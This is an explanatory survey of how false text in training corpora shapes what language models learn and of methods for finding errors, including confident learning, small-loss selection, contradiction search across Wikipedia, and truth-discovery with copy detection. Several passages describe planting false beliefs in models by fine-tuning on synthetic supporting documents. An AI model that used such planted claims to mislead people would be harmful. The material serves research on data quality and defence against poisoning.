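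Random errors need a much larger majority to displace the correct solution. With four different random errors for each correct solution, a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct one a probability of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. With two errors, the figures were 33.3% and 44.9%. The correct solution can remain the most probable even when most solutions in the corpus are wrong, because the errors are spread over many different answers, as votes can be.

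Repetition has a similar effect when the conflict is in the prompt instead of the training data. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on conflicting statements from invented sources. The models favored governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim was enough to reverse that preference.

### Style and source

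Besides frequency, the way false text clusters in a corpus also affects which version a model learns. As the first section noted, false text tends to be followed by more false text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a very small model of this situation. It first memorized individual facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which lowered its loss on the text that followed. Separating the two helps a model predict both kinds of text, so training favors picking up signs of reliability, but this doesn't by itself make the true kind more probable.

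Writing style is one such sign. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,000 invented people, each with two conflicting biographies. For example, five texts in newspaper style might give a person's birthplace as Nanjing, while five in the style of a novel gave it as Paris. After fine-tuning on all the texts, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the newspaper version a higher probability in 63.9% of comparisons. It also favored newspaper style over social media style in 60.7% of comparisons, and correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%. Each fact had only two versions, so these comparisons avoid the flaw in Krestnikov's pairwise test.

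The preference was just as strong when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so it did not come from a match between the test sentences and the newspaper texts. It also increased with model size.

Li and colleagues suspected that models learn to favor whatever style usually agrees with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they added neutral texts that supported one version or the other for some of the people, then measured the preference on people without such support. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the neutral texts supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when they supported the novels nine times out of ten.

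So style works as an indirect measure of coherence. It should help the model discount errors in careless writing, but it could also make a polished falsehood more persuasive to the model, especially if careful writers elsewhere in the corpus are usually right. The experiment used synthetic biographies and fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to real data.

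Models can learn about particular sources in a similar way. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) used two random strings as the names of two sources. Each source gave "definitions" that linked made-up aliases to famous people, for example xyz to Cleopatra. The training text also contained questions about the aliases, with answers that agreed with the first source (xyz was a queen) and disagreed with the second.

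In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. The model then answered questions about a new alias better if its definition came from the source that had been reliable earlier. The second stage did not reward this difference, because its text contained no answers that a definition could help to predict. The effect was small. It became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

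In another experiment, the first source was right 95% of the time instead of always, and the model absorbed that source's wrong definitions more than the other source's correct ones. A filter that relied on this signal would miss a reliable source's occasional mistakes, which are probably some of the most valuable errors to find.

The cause of this effect is unsettled. The first stage may leave the model in a state where learning a definition from the reliable source also improves its answers to related questions. The researchers found some evidence for this but could not confirm it. They also could not explain why, in one test, definitions from a third source, new to the model, worked even better than those from the reliable source.

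In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents that supported a false claim, and found that realistic signs of credibility had little effect. It made no difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. It did matter that the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with each other. This does not necessarily contradict the result with random strings, because the synthetic documents all supported the same claim, so the model had no occasion to learn that one institution was more reliable than another.

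### Claims that the text marks as false

A corpus often contains a falsehood together with a warning, as in a fact-checking article. A small test with single sentences only partly supports the idea that a model would learn the warning and reject the claim.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on statements that an alias "is" or "is not" a certain person. When they asked directly who the alias was, the model had absorbed the "is" statements better. On questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived, the "is" statements had no such advantage.

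Slocum and colleagues told their fine-tuned models in the prompt that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The models gave the false answer only slightly less often, although claims that plainly contradict basic knowledge were less persistent.

Correcting false passages before training can prevent most of the false answers they would cause. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 that claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said they had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the original posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, models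 trained on the original posts reported arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 for the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for neutral text.

Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others had 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a search for the original number would have missed them. In a follow-up, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that used the correct number, 24, but described the cases as "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58.3% of answers. Passages that used 183 but described the cases as charges never led to it. A check that compares only numbers between documents would therefore miss the false description of the cases as arrests for arson, which is the part that spread.

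Leaving a falsehood out of later training does not remove it. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals by adding false statements next to the true ones. After further training on text that did not mention those countries, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Later training on true statements restored the right answers, but sometimes only on direct questions. When false statements had replaced the true ones in the original corpus, the corrected models favored the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. Tian and Rizoiu also tested the models in a game where a fixed program picks a country's capital from eight cities, using the model's yes-or-no answers about groups of four. The program picked the right city 10.8% of the time, slightly less than chance. With models that had received the same extra training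 but had never seen the false statements, it was right 88.4% of the time. The damage was much smaller when the original corpus had contained both the true and false statements. In that case, the program was right 82.7% of the time with the corrected models.

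## Finding wrong labels with held-out predictions

Since ordinary training only weakly favors the truth, a filter has to examine individual items. The best-developed filters work on datasets where each example has a category label, such as reviews labeled "positive" or "negative". Researchers call wrong labels "label noise". These datasets are easier to check than ordinary text because the possible labels are few and fixed, and many examples share each one.

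Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out in *Confident Learning* (2019), is a widely used method that compares each example's label with a model's held-out prediction. It needs only one label per example, which is all that most datasets record. Dawid and Skene's procedure needs labels from several judges because it estimates accuracy from their agreement.

### How confident learning works

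The first step is to split the dataset into, say, four parts. One trains a model on three of them, uses it to predict the labels in the fourth, and repeats this until every example has a held-out prediction.

The next step is to set a threshold for each class. It is the model's average confidence in that class among the examples that carry its label:

t_j = the average of p(j; x) over all examples x labeled j,

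where p(j; x) is the predicted probability that example x has label j. Separate thresholds are useful because a model may be generally more confident about one class than another, especially if one class is much more common.

An example then counts as a member of class j if its predicted probability for j is at least t_j. If it reaches the threshold for several classes, it counts only as a member of the most probable one. The counts form a table called the confident joint, with a row for each recorded label and a column for each apparent true class.

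Suppose the examples are eight statements labeled "true" or "false".

| Recorded label | Predicted probability of "true" | Predicted probability of "false" | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0.9 | 0.1 | true |
| true | 0.8 | 0.2 | true |
| true | 0.7 | 0.3 | true |
| true | 0.2 | 0.8 | **false** |
| false | 0.1 | 0.9 | false |
| false | 0.2 | 0.8 | false |
| false | 0.4 | 0.6 | false |
| false | 0.9 | 0.1 | **true** |

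The threshold for "true" is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.65, and the threshold for "false" is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.6. The method flags the fourth statement because its probability of 0.8 for "false" is above 0.6, and the last statement because its probability of 0.9 for "true" is above 0.65. The confident joint has 3 and 1 in its first row and 1 and 3 in its second, so the estimated error rate is 25% for each label.

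In larger datasets, some examples reach no threshold, so the method leaves them out of its counts. It then scales each row of counts to add up to the total number of examples with that label. If 100 statements are labeled "true", and the method counts 60 as true and 20 as false and leaves out 20, it estimates that 100 × 20/80 = 25 of the labels are wrong.

The simplest way to clean the data is to remove every flagged example. Another way is to use the confident joint only to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong, then remove that many examples from the class, starting with those whose recorded label has the lowest predicted probability. One then retrains the model on the rest, giving extra weight to classes whose members often had wrong labels. Replacing a label with the predicted class keeps the example, but it adds a new error whenever the prediction is wrong.

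### When the model learns the mistake

Suppose the fourth statement is the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains. The method flagged it because the held-out model gave "true" a probability of only 0.2. But the rest of the dataset might contain many rewordings of the myth, all labeled "true". A model trained on them could give "true" a probability of 0.9 even though this statement was held out.

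If the other seven predictions stay the same, the threshold for "true" rises to 0.825. The myth's probability for "false" is now 0.1, below the 0.6 needed for a flag. The estimated error rate among statements labeled "true" falls from 25% to zero, although the label is still wrong. Removing duplicates before splitting the data would help with exact copies, but not with a myth that many people have written in their own words.

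### What the guarantee requires

Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning can find every wrong label exactly, under certain conditions. The main one is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class. Annotators may confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but every photo of a leopard must be equally likely to be mislabeled.

The simplest version of the theorem also assumes ideal predictions, meaning probabilities that match these error rates. If annotators mislabel 10% of true statements and 10% of false ones, the ideal model gives every true statement a 90% probability of being labeled "true" and every false statement a 10% probability. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the threshold for "true" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so all true statements fall above it and all false ones below.

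A more general version of the theorem allows errors in every prediction, as long as they are too small to move a probability across its threshold. For instance, a photo of a dog might be labeled "fox", and the threshold for dogs might be 0.8. If the ideal probability of "dog" is 0.9, the method still finds the wrong label when the model gives 0.85, but not when it gives 0.75. The theorem also requires each label to be more common among real members of its class than among members of any other class. With two classes, this means assuming that annotators do better than guessing.

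Shared errors violate the main condition. Suppose one false statement in ten is a myth that annotators always label "true", and every other label is correct. The error rate for false statements is 10%, so the ideal model in the theorem gives each of them a 10% probability of the label "true". A model that learns to recognize the myths would instead give the myths a probability of nearly 100% and other false statements nearly zero. It would predict the annotators' labels more accurately, but this method could not use its predictions to find the errors.

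In their main test of detection, Northcutt and colleagues used errors that satisfied the condition. They randomly changed labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, at fixed error rates for each class. With 20% wrong labels, the method found 86% to 88% of them, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. With 40% wrong labels, retraining on the cleaned data raised accuracy from about 60% to 87%. With 70% wrong labels, retraining raised accuracy only from 27% to 32% in the setting with the most evenly spread errors.

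### Real errors in benchmark datasets

Naturally occurring errors are harder to find. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound, mainly to their test sets. Five paid workers then examined each flagged example, or only a sample of them for the two largest datasets. The workers saw the recorded label and the model's preferred label in random order, and chose one, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

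| Dataset | Examples flagged | Checked flags that were correct | Estimated wrong labels in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | 93 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 2.90% |
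| Amazon Reviews | 533,249 | 73% | 3.90% |

Across all ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, and the estimated error rate was 3.3%. That error rate is a minimum, since nobody checked the examples that the method did not flag.

Experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of them flagged, to estimate how many errors confident learning had missed. They judged 41% of the flagged labels wrong, and 16% of the others. Since the method had flagged only about 11% of the dataset, these figures imply that the total error rate is closer to 20% than to 6%, and that the method found only about a quarter of the wrong labels. More than half of the errors it missed were images that fit two labels equally well. It appears to do better on clear-cut mistakes, finding about 40% of the images where the experts preferred the model's label to the recorded one.

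*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) provides a more complete check. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. A human review of all 40,000 test pages found that 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. Larson and Leach then applied confident learning with eleven models. Depending on the model, the method estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0% and found 10.5% to 22.8% of these wrong or doubtful labels. Between 40% and 57% of its flags were correct.

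A simpler rule, which flags every page whose predicted category differs from its label, found more of the bad labels (23.5% to 38.4%), and its flags were only slightly less accurate. Relabeling pages with the model's predictions would have been risky, even for pages with a clearly better category. When the method flagged such a page, the model's prediction matched the reviewers' category in 67% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

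The category "letter" had the most wrong labels, 30.7% in the test set, but the method found only 12.3% of them. In the whole dataset, the reviewers moved 3,878 pages out of this category, 3,253 of which were memos. Errors this consistent may be partly predictable from other features of the page. Most pages carry an identification code from the lawsuits, and a classifier that used only the codes reached 69% accuracy. Also, 35% of the test pages had a near-duplicate in the training set. A model could use either clue to reproduce a wrong label on a page it had not seen, though Larson and Leach did not test whether this explains the missed errors.

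The most accurate of the eleven models, LayoutLMv3, found the fewest bad labels and gave the lowest estimate of the error rate. This fits the concern that a better model reproduces more of the annotators' mistakes, but the other ten models show no clear trend.

Northcutt and colleagues also tested 34 models on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which the workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large model, ranked first when scored against the original, wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 moved from last to first.

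Part of this reversal may come from how the researchers chose the images. For each one, another model from the ResNet family had disagreed with the recorded label, and human workers had sided with that model. This selection probably favors similar models. The researchers leave open whether the large models had learned errors from the training data or whether their designers had tuned them too closely to the test labels.

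### What a network learns first

Cross-validation requires training several models. The order in which a single network learns its examples can also give a signal of which labels are wrong, and it takes less computation. Training usually takes many passes through the data, called epochs, and a large network can eventually memorize even random labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize the rest. They trained a network for one epoch from 100 different starting points. With real images, it classified many examples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty.

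In a dataset with scattered wrong labels, the correctly labeled examples dominate early training because their effects add up. As *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) explains, the network's early predictions for mislabeled examples therefore tend to match the true labels. Later the network memorizes the wrong labels, and its predictions stop disagreeing with them.

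A network can learn the correct pattern even when random errors are very common. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labeled copies of digit images for each correctly labeled one. Only about 11 in every 101 labels were correct, compared with the 10.1 expected by chance, but a network trained on this data still recognized over 90% of new digits. When they made one wrong label more common than the others, accuracy stayed about the same until that label was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

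Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a related result for errors spread evenly over K classes. With enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the error rate is below (K − 1)/K. At that limit, the correct label is no more common than any particular wrong one. The limit is 90% for ten classes but only 50% for two, such as "true" and "false".

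### Selecting examples with a small loss

Training only on examples with a small loss turns this learning order into a filter. The loss is 0.11 if the network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, and 1.61 if it gives 0.2. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao et al., 2018) trains two networks at once. In each small batch of data, each network selects the examples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them, because a single network training on its own selection would reinforce its own mistakes.

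The share of each batch that the networks keep in epoch T is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1),

where τ is the proportion of wrong labels. If 45% of the labels are wrong, the share falls by 4.5 percentage points per epoch until it reaches 55% in the tenth. The networks thus use nearly everything while they learn the main patterns, and drop the suspicious examples before they can memorize them.

Han and colleagues tested this on digit images with two kinds of label error. In one, half of the labels were random. In the other, 45% of the images of each digit were labeled as one particular other digit.

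| Training method | Accuracy, 50% random errors | Accuracy, 45% consistent swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.1% | 56.5% |
| One network selects its own examples | 90.1% | 80.9% |
| Two networks select for each other | 91.3% | 87.6% |

The second network helps more with consistent swaps, but even then most labels for each digit are correct. If most labels for a recognizable kind of example were wrong, both networks would learn the mistake early, and the wrong labels would have a small loss. The experiments also assumed that the proportion of wrong labels was known. Han and colleagues suggest estimating it from a validation set, which would be external feedback if people had checked the labels in that set.

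*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes a way to set a threshold without such labels. For each example, the method measures how far the network's score for the recorded label exceeds its highest score for any other label, and averages this margin over training. It also assigns some examples to an invented extra class, so their labels are certainly wrong. Any other example is treated as suspicious if its average margin is similar to theirs.

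This comparison works best if real errors resemble synthetic ones, and human errors may not. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human errors with synthetic errors at the same rate and found that networks memorized the human errors more easily. People tend to mislabel misleading images, so their errors follow features that a network can learn. A filter therefore has less time to catch the wrong labels before their loss becomes small.

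### Rare examples that look like errors

Held-out predictions and training order both measure how well an example fits the rest of the data, but a correct label on an unusual example also fits badly. The statement "A day on Venus is longer than a year on Venus" is true, but a model trained on statements about other planets might give "true" a probability of 0.2. In the table of eight statements, its correct label would look the same as a wrong one.

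Confident learning has made this mistake on real data. In the audit of ten datasets, it flagged a correctly labeled photo of an airplane taken from inside the cockpit, looking out at the runway. In an earlier experiment on Amazon reviews, it flagged sarcastic one-star reviews such as "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", for which the model predicted five stars. The model averaged the features of individual words and word sequences, so it had little chance of recognizing sarcasm.

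Filtering may also remove examples mostly from one class. Shevchenko and Bruches compared confident learning with Dataset Cartography, which averages the probability a model gives each recorded label over ten epochs and removes examples with a low average. In the dataset of acceptable and unacceptable Russian sentences, the unacceptable ones are the minority, yet they made up 1,289 of the 1,567 examples that confident learning removed and 1,160 of the 1,234 that Dataset Cartography removed.

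Nobody checked how many of those labels were wrong. Annotators may have made more mistakes on unacceptable sentences, since acceptability is partly a matter of judgment. But unacceptable sentences were also the minority class, so the model had fewer examples to learn from, and its confidence was likely to be low even when the labels were right. The lower test score after filtering suggests that many of the removed sentences were useful.

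More data can separate rare examples from scattered errors. Other cockpit photos labeled "airplane" would make the unusual photo's label easier to predict, but they would not help predict a random wrong label. If the dataset contains only one such photo, a person has to look at it, so it is safer to use the flags to prioritize human review than to delete flagged examples automatically. In the expert review of ImageNet, a flagged image was 2.6 times as likely to have a wrong label as an unflagged one.

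### From labels to free text

These methods carry over fairly directly to language-model data that has a fixed set of answers. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, applied them to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They rescale the model's probabilities for the answers A, B, C and D to sum to one. If a model assigns 0.30 to A, 0.20 in total to the other three options, and the rest to unrelated words, its confidence in A is 0.30/0.50 = 60%. Their filter flags a recorded answer if two models both assign high confidence to a different answer.

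The filter needs confidence scores that match the models' actual accuracy, so Hao and colleagues adjusted the scores using questions with recorded answers. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 18 to 9 percentage points for one language model on new MMLU questions, and from 26 to 3 points for an image model on ImageNet. The second model does not help with a misconception that both models have learned.

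Free text has no such list of options. A model may put almost all its probability on the correct date for the Peace of Westphalia but split it among "in 1648", "in October 1648" and "at the end of the Thirty Years' War". Each wording then has a low probability, although none is false. Longer passages also tend to have lower probabilities, whether or not they are true. Shevchenko and Bruches limit their conclusions to classification for a similar reason, since "label error" means something different when a model generates text.

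One can recover a fixed set of answers by treating each sentence as a claim that is either true or false. But authors normally present their statements as true, so nearly every sentence in the corpus would have the label "true". Confident learning could not calculate a threshold for "false", because that threshold is an average over examples labeled "false". Altering sentences would create such examples, but the filter would then learn to find errors like those. A filter trained on swapped dates, for example, would learn little that helps it detect the brain myth.

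Held-out predictions also take a lot of compute for a large language model. Four-part cross-validation would mean training the model four times, each time without a different quarter of the corpus. Using an existing model takes much less compute, but that model may have memorized the sentence being checked.

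## Finding contradictions between documents

Free text has no fixed labels to predict, but one can compare it with other text in the corpus. If one page dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1648 and another to 1684, at least one of them is wrong, and finding the conflict requires no examples labeled "false". Psychology research cited in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that people struggle to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting claims are far apart. In a corpus, the two claims may be in different documents.

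### How the search works

Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE, a system that searches Wikipedia for contradictions. A language model first splits each passage into single facts that make sense on their own. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer yields the fact "Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936". CLAIRE then retrieves passages on the same subject, such as Costa's own article, which gives his date of birth as 27 February 1902. The model judges whether any passage contradicts the fact, which in this case requires working out that Costa turned 34 in 1936. CLAIRE gives each fact an inconsistency score from 0 to 1 so that reviewers can start with the most likely contradictions.

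Retrieval keeps the number of comparisons manageable. To build a test set, the researchers extracted 89,300 facts from 10,000 passages. These facts form almost 4 billion pairs, but comparing each fact with 20 retrieved passages takes fewer than 2 million comparisons. However, contradictions that retrieval misses never reach the model. *LegalWiz* (2025), which searches synthetic legal documents, reduces the work further with a small classifier. The large language model examines only the sentence pairs that the classifier labels as contradictions or judges with a confidence of 70% or less.

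CLAIRE can search up to ten times for one fact, using what it has found to choose the next query. It can also look up a technical term or compare people with similar names. Repeated searches help when a contradiction involves more than two passages. For example, one article dates the first readable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. Another says the sentence is on a seal from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates that seal to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century BC.

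### Contradictions in Wikipedia

The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from the English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and manual checks confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. The 99% confidence interval is 1.6% to 5.0%, or between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts in the whole encyclopedia.

Semnani and colleagues call 3.3% a lower bound because CLAIRE misses some contradictions, although given sampling error the true minimum could be nearer 1.6%. The figure includes the correct side of a contradiction and leaves out errors that no other passage contradicts, so it is not an error rate.

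The share of claims flagged as inconsistent varied by subject: 17.7% for history, 16.9% for everyday life, 14.3% for society and social sciences, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. These rates are all above the 3.3% figure, probably because they include flags that nobody had confirmed; an appendix calls the claims "potentially inconsistent". They are more useful for comparing subjects than for estimating how many facts conflict. Even the comparison is uncertain, because history articles may repeat more dates and names that appear elsewhere, which gives the search more to compare.

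Contradictions also affect datasets for testing fact-checking systems. In one of them, FEVEROUS, 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported by Wikipedia conflict with another part of Wikipedia. The label for such a claim depends on which article the annotator read.

### How often the flags are right

Semnani and colleagues built WikiCollide, a set of 955 facts with human labels, to measure contradiction detection. A filter first reduced the 89,300 extracted facts to 1,880 that seemed likely to conflict with something. Annotators then discarded about half of these because the extracted fact did not match its source paragraph. The researchers and 17 recruited annotators with graduate degrees labeled the rest and found contradictions for 331. The recruited annotators spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact.

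On the test half of WikiCollide, CLAIRE had the best AUROC of the automatic systems, 0.751. A simpler system that retrieved passages once and judged them together reached 0.730, so CLAIRE's repeated searches helped only a little. CLAIRE classified 69.3% of the facts correctly, compared with 59.0% for calling every fact consistent. Its real accuracy may be lower, because the annotators worked from evidence that CLAIRE had gathered and may have labeled some facts consistent when it had missed a contradiction.

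Many false alarms come from differences that are not contradictions. CLAIRE confuses people who share a name, compares figures from different years, and flags acceptable rounding. For instance, the annotators did not count it as a contradiction when one article converted the 5-cent New York subway fare of 1904 to $2 in 2023 money and another converted it to $1.70. Databases have the same problem. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, compared websites that report stock and flight data and attributed nearly half of the conflicts to ambiguity. For example, most flight sites gave the time of leaving the gate as the departure time, but some gave the takeoff time.

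CLAIRE is more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes checking one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes checking another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. With CLAIRE they found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour, and seven of the eight said it made them more confident. The researchers chose articles with several known inconsistencies, so the benefit may be smaller on a typical page. Some editors complained about false alarms. One said CLAIRE treated Georgian and Palladian architecture as mutually exclusive.

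The search uses only the corpus and the model, but people checked the facts extracted for WikiCollide and confirmed the contradictions. The model was GPT-4o, a chat assistant, so these results don't show what a base model could do alone.

### Choosing a side

A contradiction does not show which side is wrong, so a further step has to decide which to accept. A majority vote will pick a popular myth even if a few pages dispute it, and a myth that nobody disputes produces no contradiction to find.

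Before large language models, database researchers developed "truth discovery" methods, which resolve conflicts between sources by estimating how reliable each source is. They rate a source as more reliable if its claims seem correct, and a claim as more credible if reliable sources make it. Like Dawid and Skene's procedure, they alternate between the two estimates.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, use a simple version of this. Every source starts with the same weight, and the answer with the most weight wins each question. The method then calculates w, the share of a source's answers that match the winners, and gives the source a new weight

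v = N·w − 1,

where N is the number of sources. Suppose five encyclopedias give these dates:

| Event | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Tordesillas | 1494 | 1494 | 1449 | 1492 | 1495 |
| Peace of Augsburg | 1555 | 1555 | 1555 | 1556 | 1565 |
| Edict of Nantes | 1598 | 1598 | 1589 | 1598 | 1596 |
| Peace of Westphalia | 1648 | 1648 | 1684 | 1684 | 1684 |
| Treaty of Utrecht | 1713 | 1713 | 1731 | 1714 | 1713 |

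In the first round, the correct date wins in every case except Westphalia, where 1684 wins by three votes to two. A and B match four of the five winners, so w = 0.8 and their new weight is 5 × 0.8 − 1 = 3. C, D and E each match two, so w = 0.4 and their new weight is 1. In the second round, 1648 has a weight of 6 and 1684 has a weight of 3, so the correct date wins. After another update, A and B have a weight of 4, the others have 0, and the answers no longer change.

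To apply this to text, Hwang and colleagues have a language model answer each question once per source, using only that source's documents. They group answers with the same meaning, so "in 1648" and "in the year 1648" count as votes for the same date. The method did better than a plain majority vote in tests with artificial sources that differed in reliability.

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues applied the idea to 2.8 billion facts that Google's software had extracted from the web. They estimated extraction errors separately, so that a page would not lose trust because the software had misread it. In one example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan. If each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page multiplies the odds of its answer by 10 × 0.6/0.4 = 15. The two extra pages make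 "American" 225 times as likely as "Kenyan" and give it a probability of 99.5%. This calculation assumes the pages err independently.

The system scored 119 million pages. The researchers examined 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. They rejected the other 15 because the sampled facts were trivial, off topic or badly extracted rather than false. Fifteen popular gossip sites all scored in the bottom half.

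Some external feedback made the system much better at ranking true facts above false ones. When the initial trust scores came from Freebase, a database of facts, instead of a default value, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.439 to 0.693 (random ranking would give about 0.12). The gain may be partly artificial, since Freebase also supplied most of the test labels.

### Detecting copied errors

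Suppose encyclopedias D and E had copied all their dates from C. C's four wrong dates would then each win by three votes to two, and its one correct date would be unanimous. C, D and E would each get a weight of 4, and A and B would get 0. Further rounds would not change these weights, so the method would favor the wrong dates more strongly than a simple vote would.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, detect copying from the errors that sources share. Two independent sources will often agree on a true answer, because there is only one, but they rarely make the same mistake. Suppose that each source errs on 20% of questions, there are 100 possible wrong answers to each, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. The probabilities for one question are then:

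| What the two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 64% | 76.8% | × 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.04% | 16% | × 400 |
| Different answers | 35.96% | 7.2% | × 0.2 |

The method gives less weight to votes from sources that probably copied others. Because the false answers aren't known at first, it alternates between estimating which sources copy and estimating which answers are true. In one example with five sources, two of which copied from a third, it found all five correct answers by the fourth round. TruthFinder, an earlier truth-discovery method that does not detect copying, accepted every answer from the copied source.

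Copying was easier to detect in that example because the two independent sources disagreed on two answers, so they looked less alike than the copies. In the encyclopedia example, A and B agree on every date, and so do C, D and E. Without other sources for comparison, the method could not identify which group was copying.

Popular myths are harder to catch than copied databases because two pages that repeat the brain myth may have little else in common. Even if the method started with the myth marked as false, disagreement on four other questions would cancel the effect of the shared error, since 400 × 0.2⁴ = 0.64. A simulation by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava shows the same weakness. Against 25 ordinary sources, 1,000 sources that copied everything from one falsifier could not get any false answer accepted. When the copiers chose half of their other answers at random, six falsifying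 sources were enough to get a false answer accepted.

### Results on real data

Researchers have tested these methods on author lists from online bookstores and on data from the stock and flight websites. The table shows how often each method chose the right answer. The copy-detecting versions also estimate each source's accuracy and account for similarity between answers.

| Method | Book authors | Stocks | Flights |
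|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| TruthFinder | 83% | 91.1% | 79.3% |
| With copy detection | 89% | 89.2% | 94.3% |

TruthFinder did worse than a simple vote on flights because several inaccurate sites shared data. One group of four sites was right only 53% of the time. Sites in such a group repeated the same errors, so TruthFinder rated them as accurate and gave low ratings to the sites that disagreed. When Li and colleagues kept only one site from each group they knew to share data, the simple vote's accuracy rose to 92.7%.

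Copy detection made results worse on the stock data because the detector treated figures very close to the truth as false, and so counted agreement between accurate sites as copying. No method was best on all the data.

When Li and colleagues gave the methods source accuracies measured against the airlines' own data, every method beat the simple vote on flights, and TruthFinder rose from 79.3% to 95.7%. They also examined 20 flight errors that remained with copy detection. Correct information about the sources' accuracy and copying would have fixed 12 of them. In seven of the other eight, more than half of the sites gave the same wrong answer, and at most three agreed with the airline.

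## Asking the model about each claim

A search for contradictions can check a fact only if another passage bears on it and the search finds that passage. A simpler filter asks the model about one claim at a time and uses its answer as a score. Because the model has trained on the corpus, its answer can reflect many documents without retrieval.

Most of the evidence about such scores comes from a different task, in which a model checks an answer it has just written. In that task, the original question can be asked again to see whether the answer changes. A claim in a corpus comes from someone else and usually arrives without a question. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, therefore consider repeated sampling unsuitable for checking such claims. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable and Efficient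 Non-Factual Content Detection*, could not run two sampling methods on a set of standalone statements because they had no questions to ask the model.

### Three scores for one claim

Suppose a page dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1684. The most direct score is the probability that the model gives to "True" when a prompt asks about this claim:

P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")].

If "True" gets a probability of 0.12, "False" gets 0.48, and unrelated words get the rest, the score is 0.12/0.60 = 0.2. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer and then used P(True) to estimate whether it was correct. The estimates improved when the model could first consider several other answers it had sampled. P(True) requires only a statement, so one can also apply it to text that someone else wrote.

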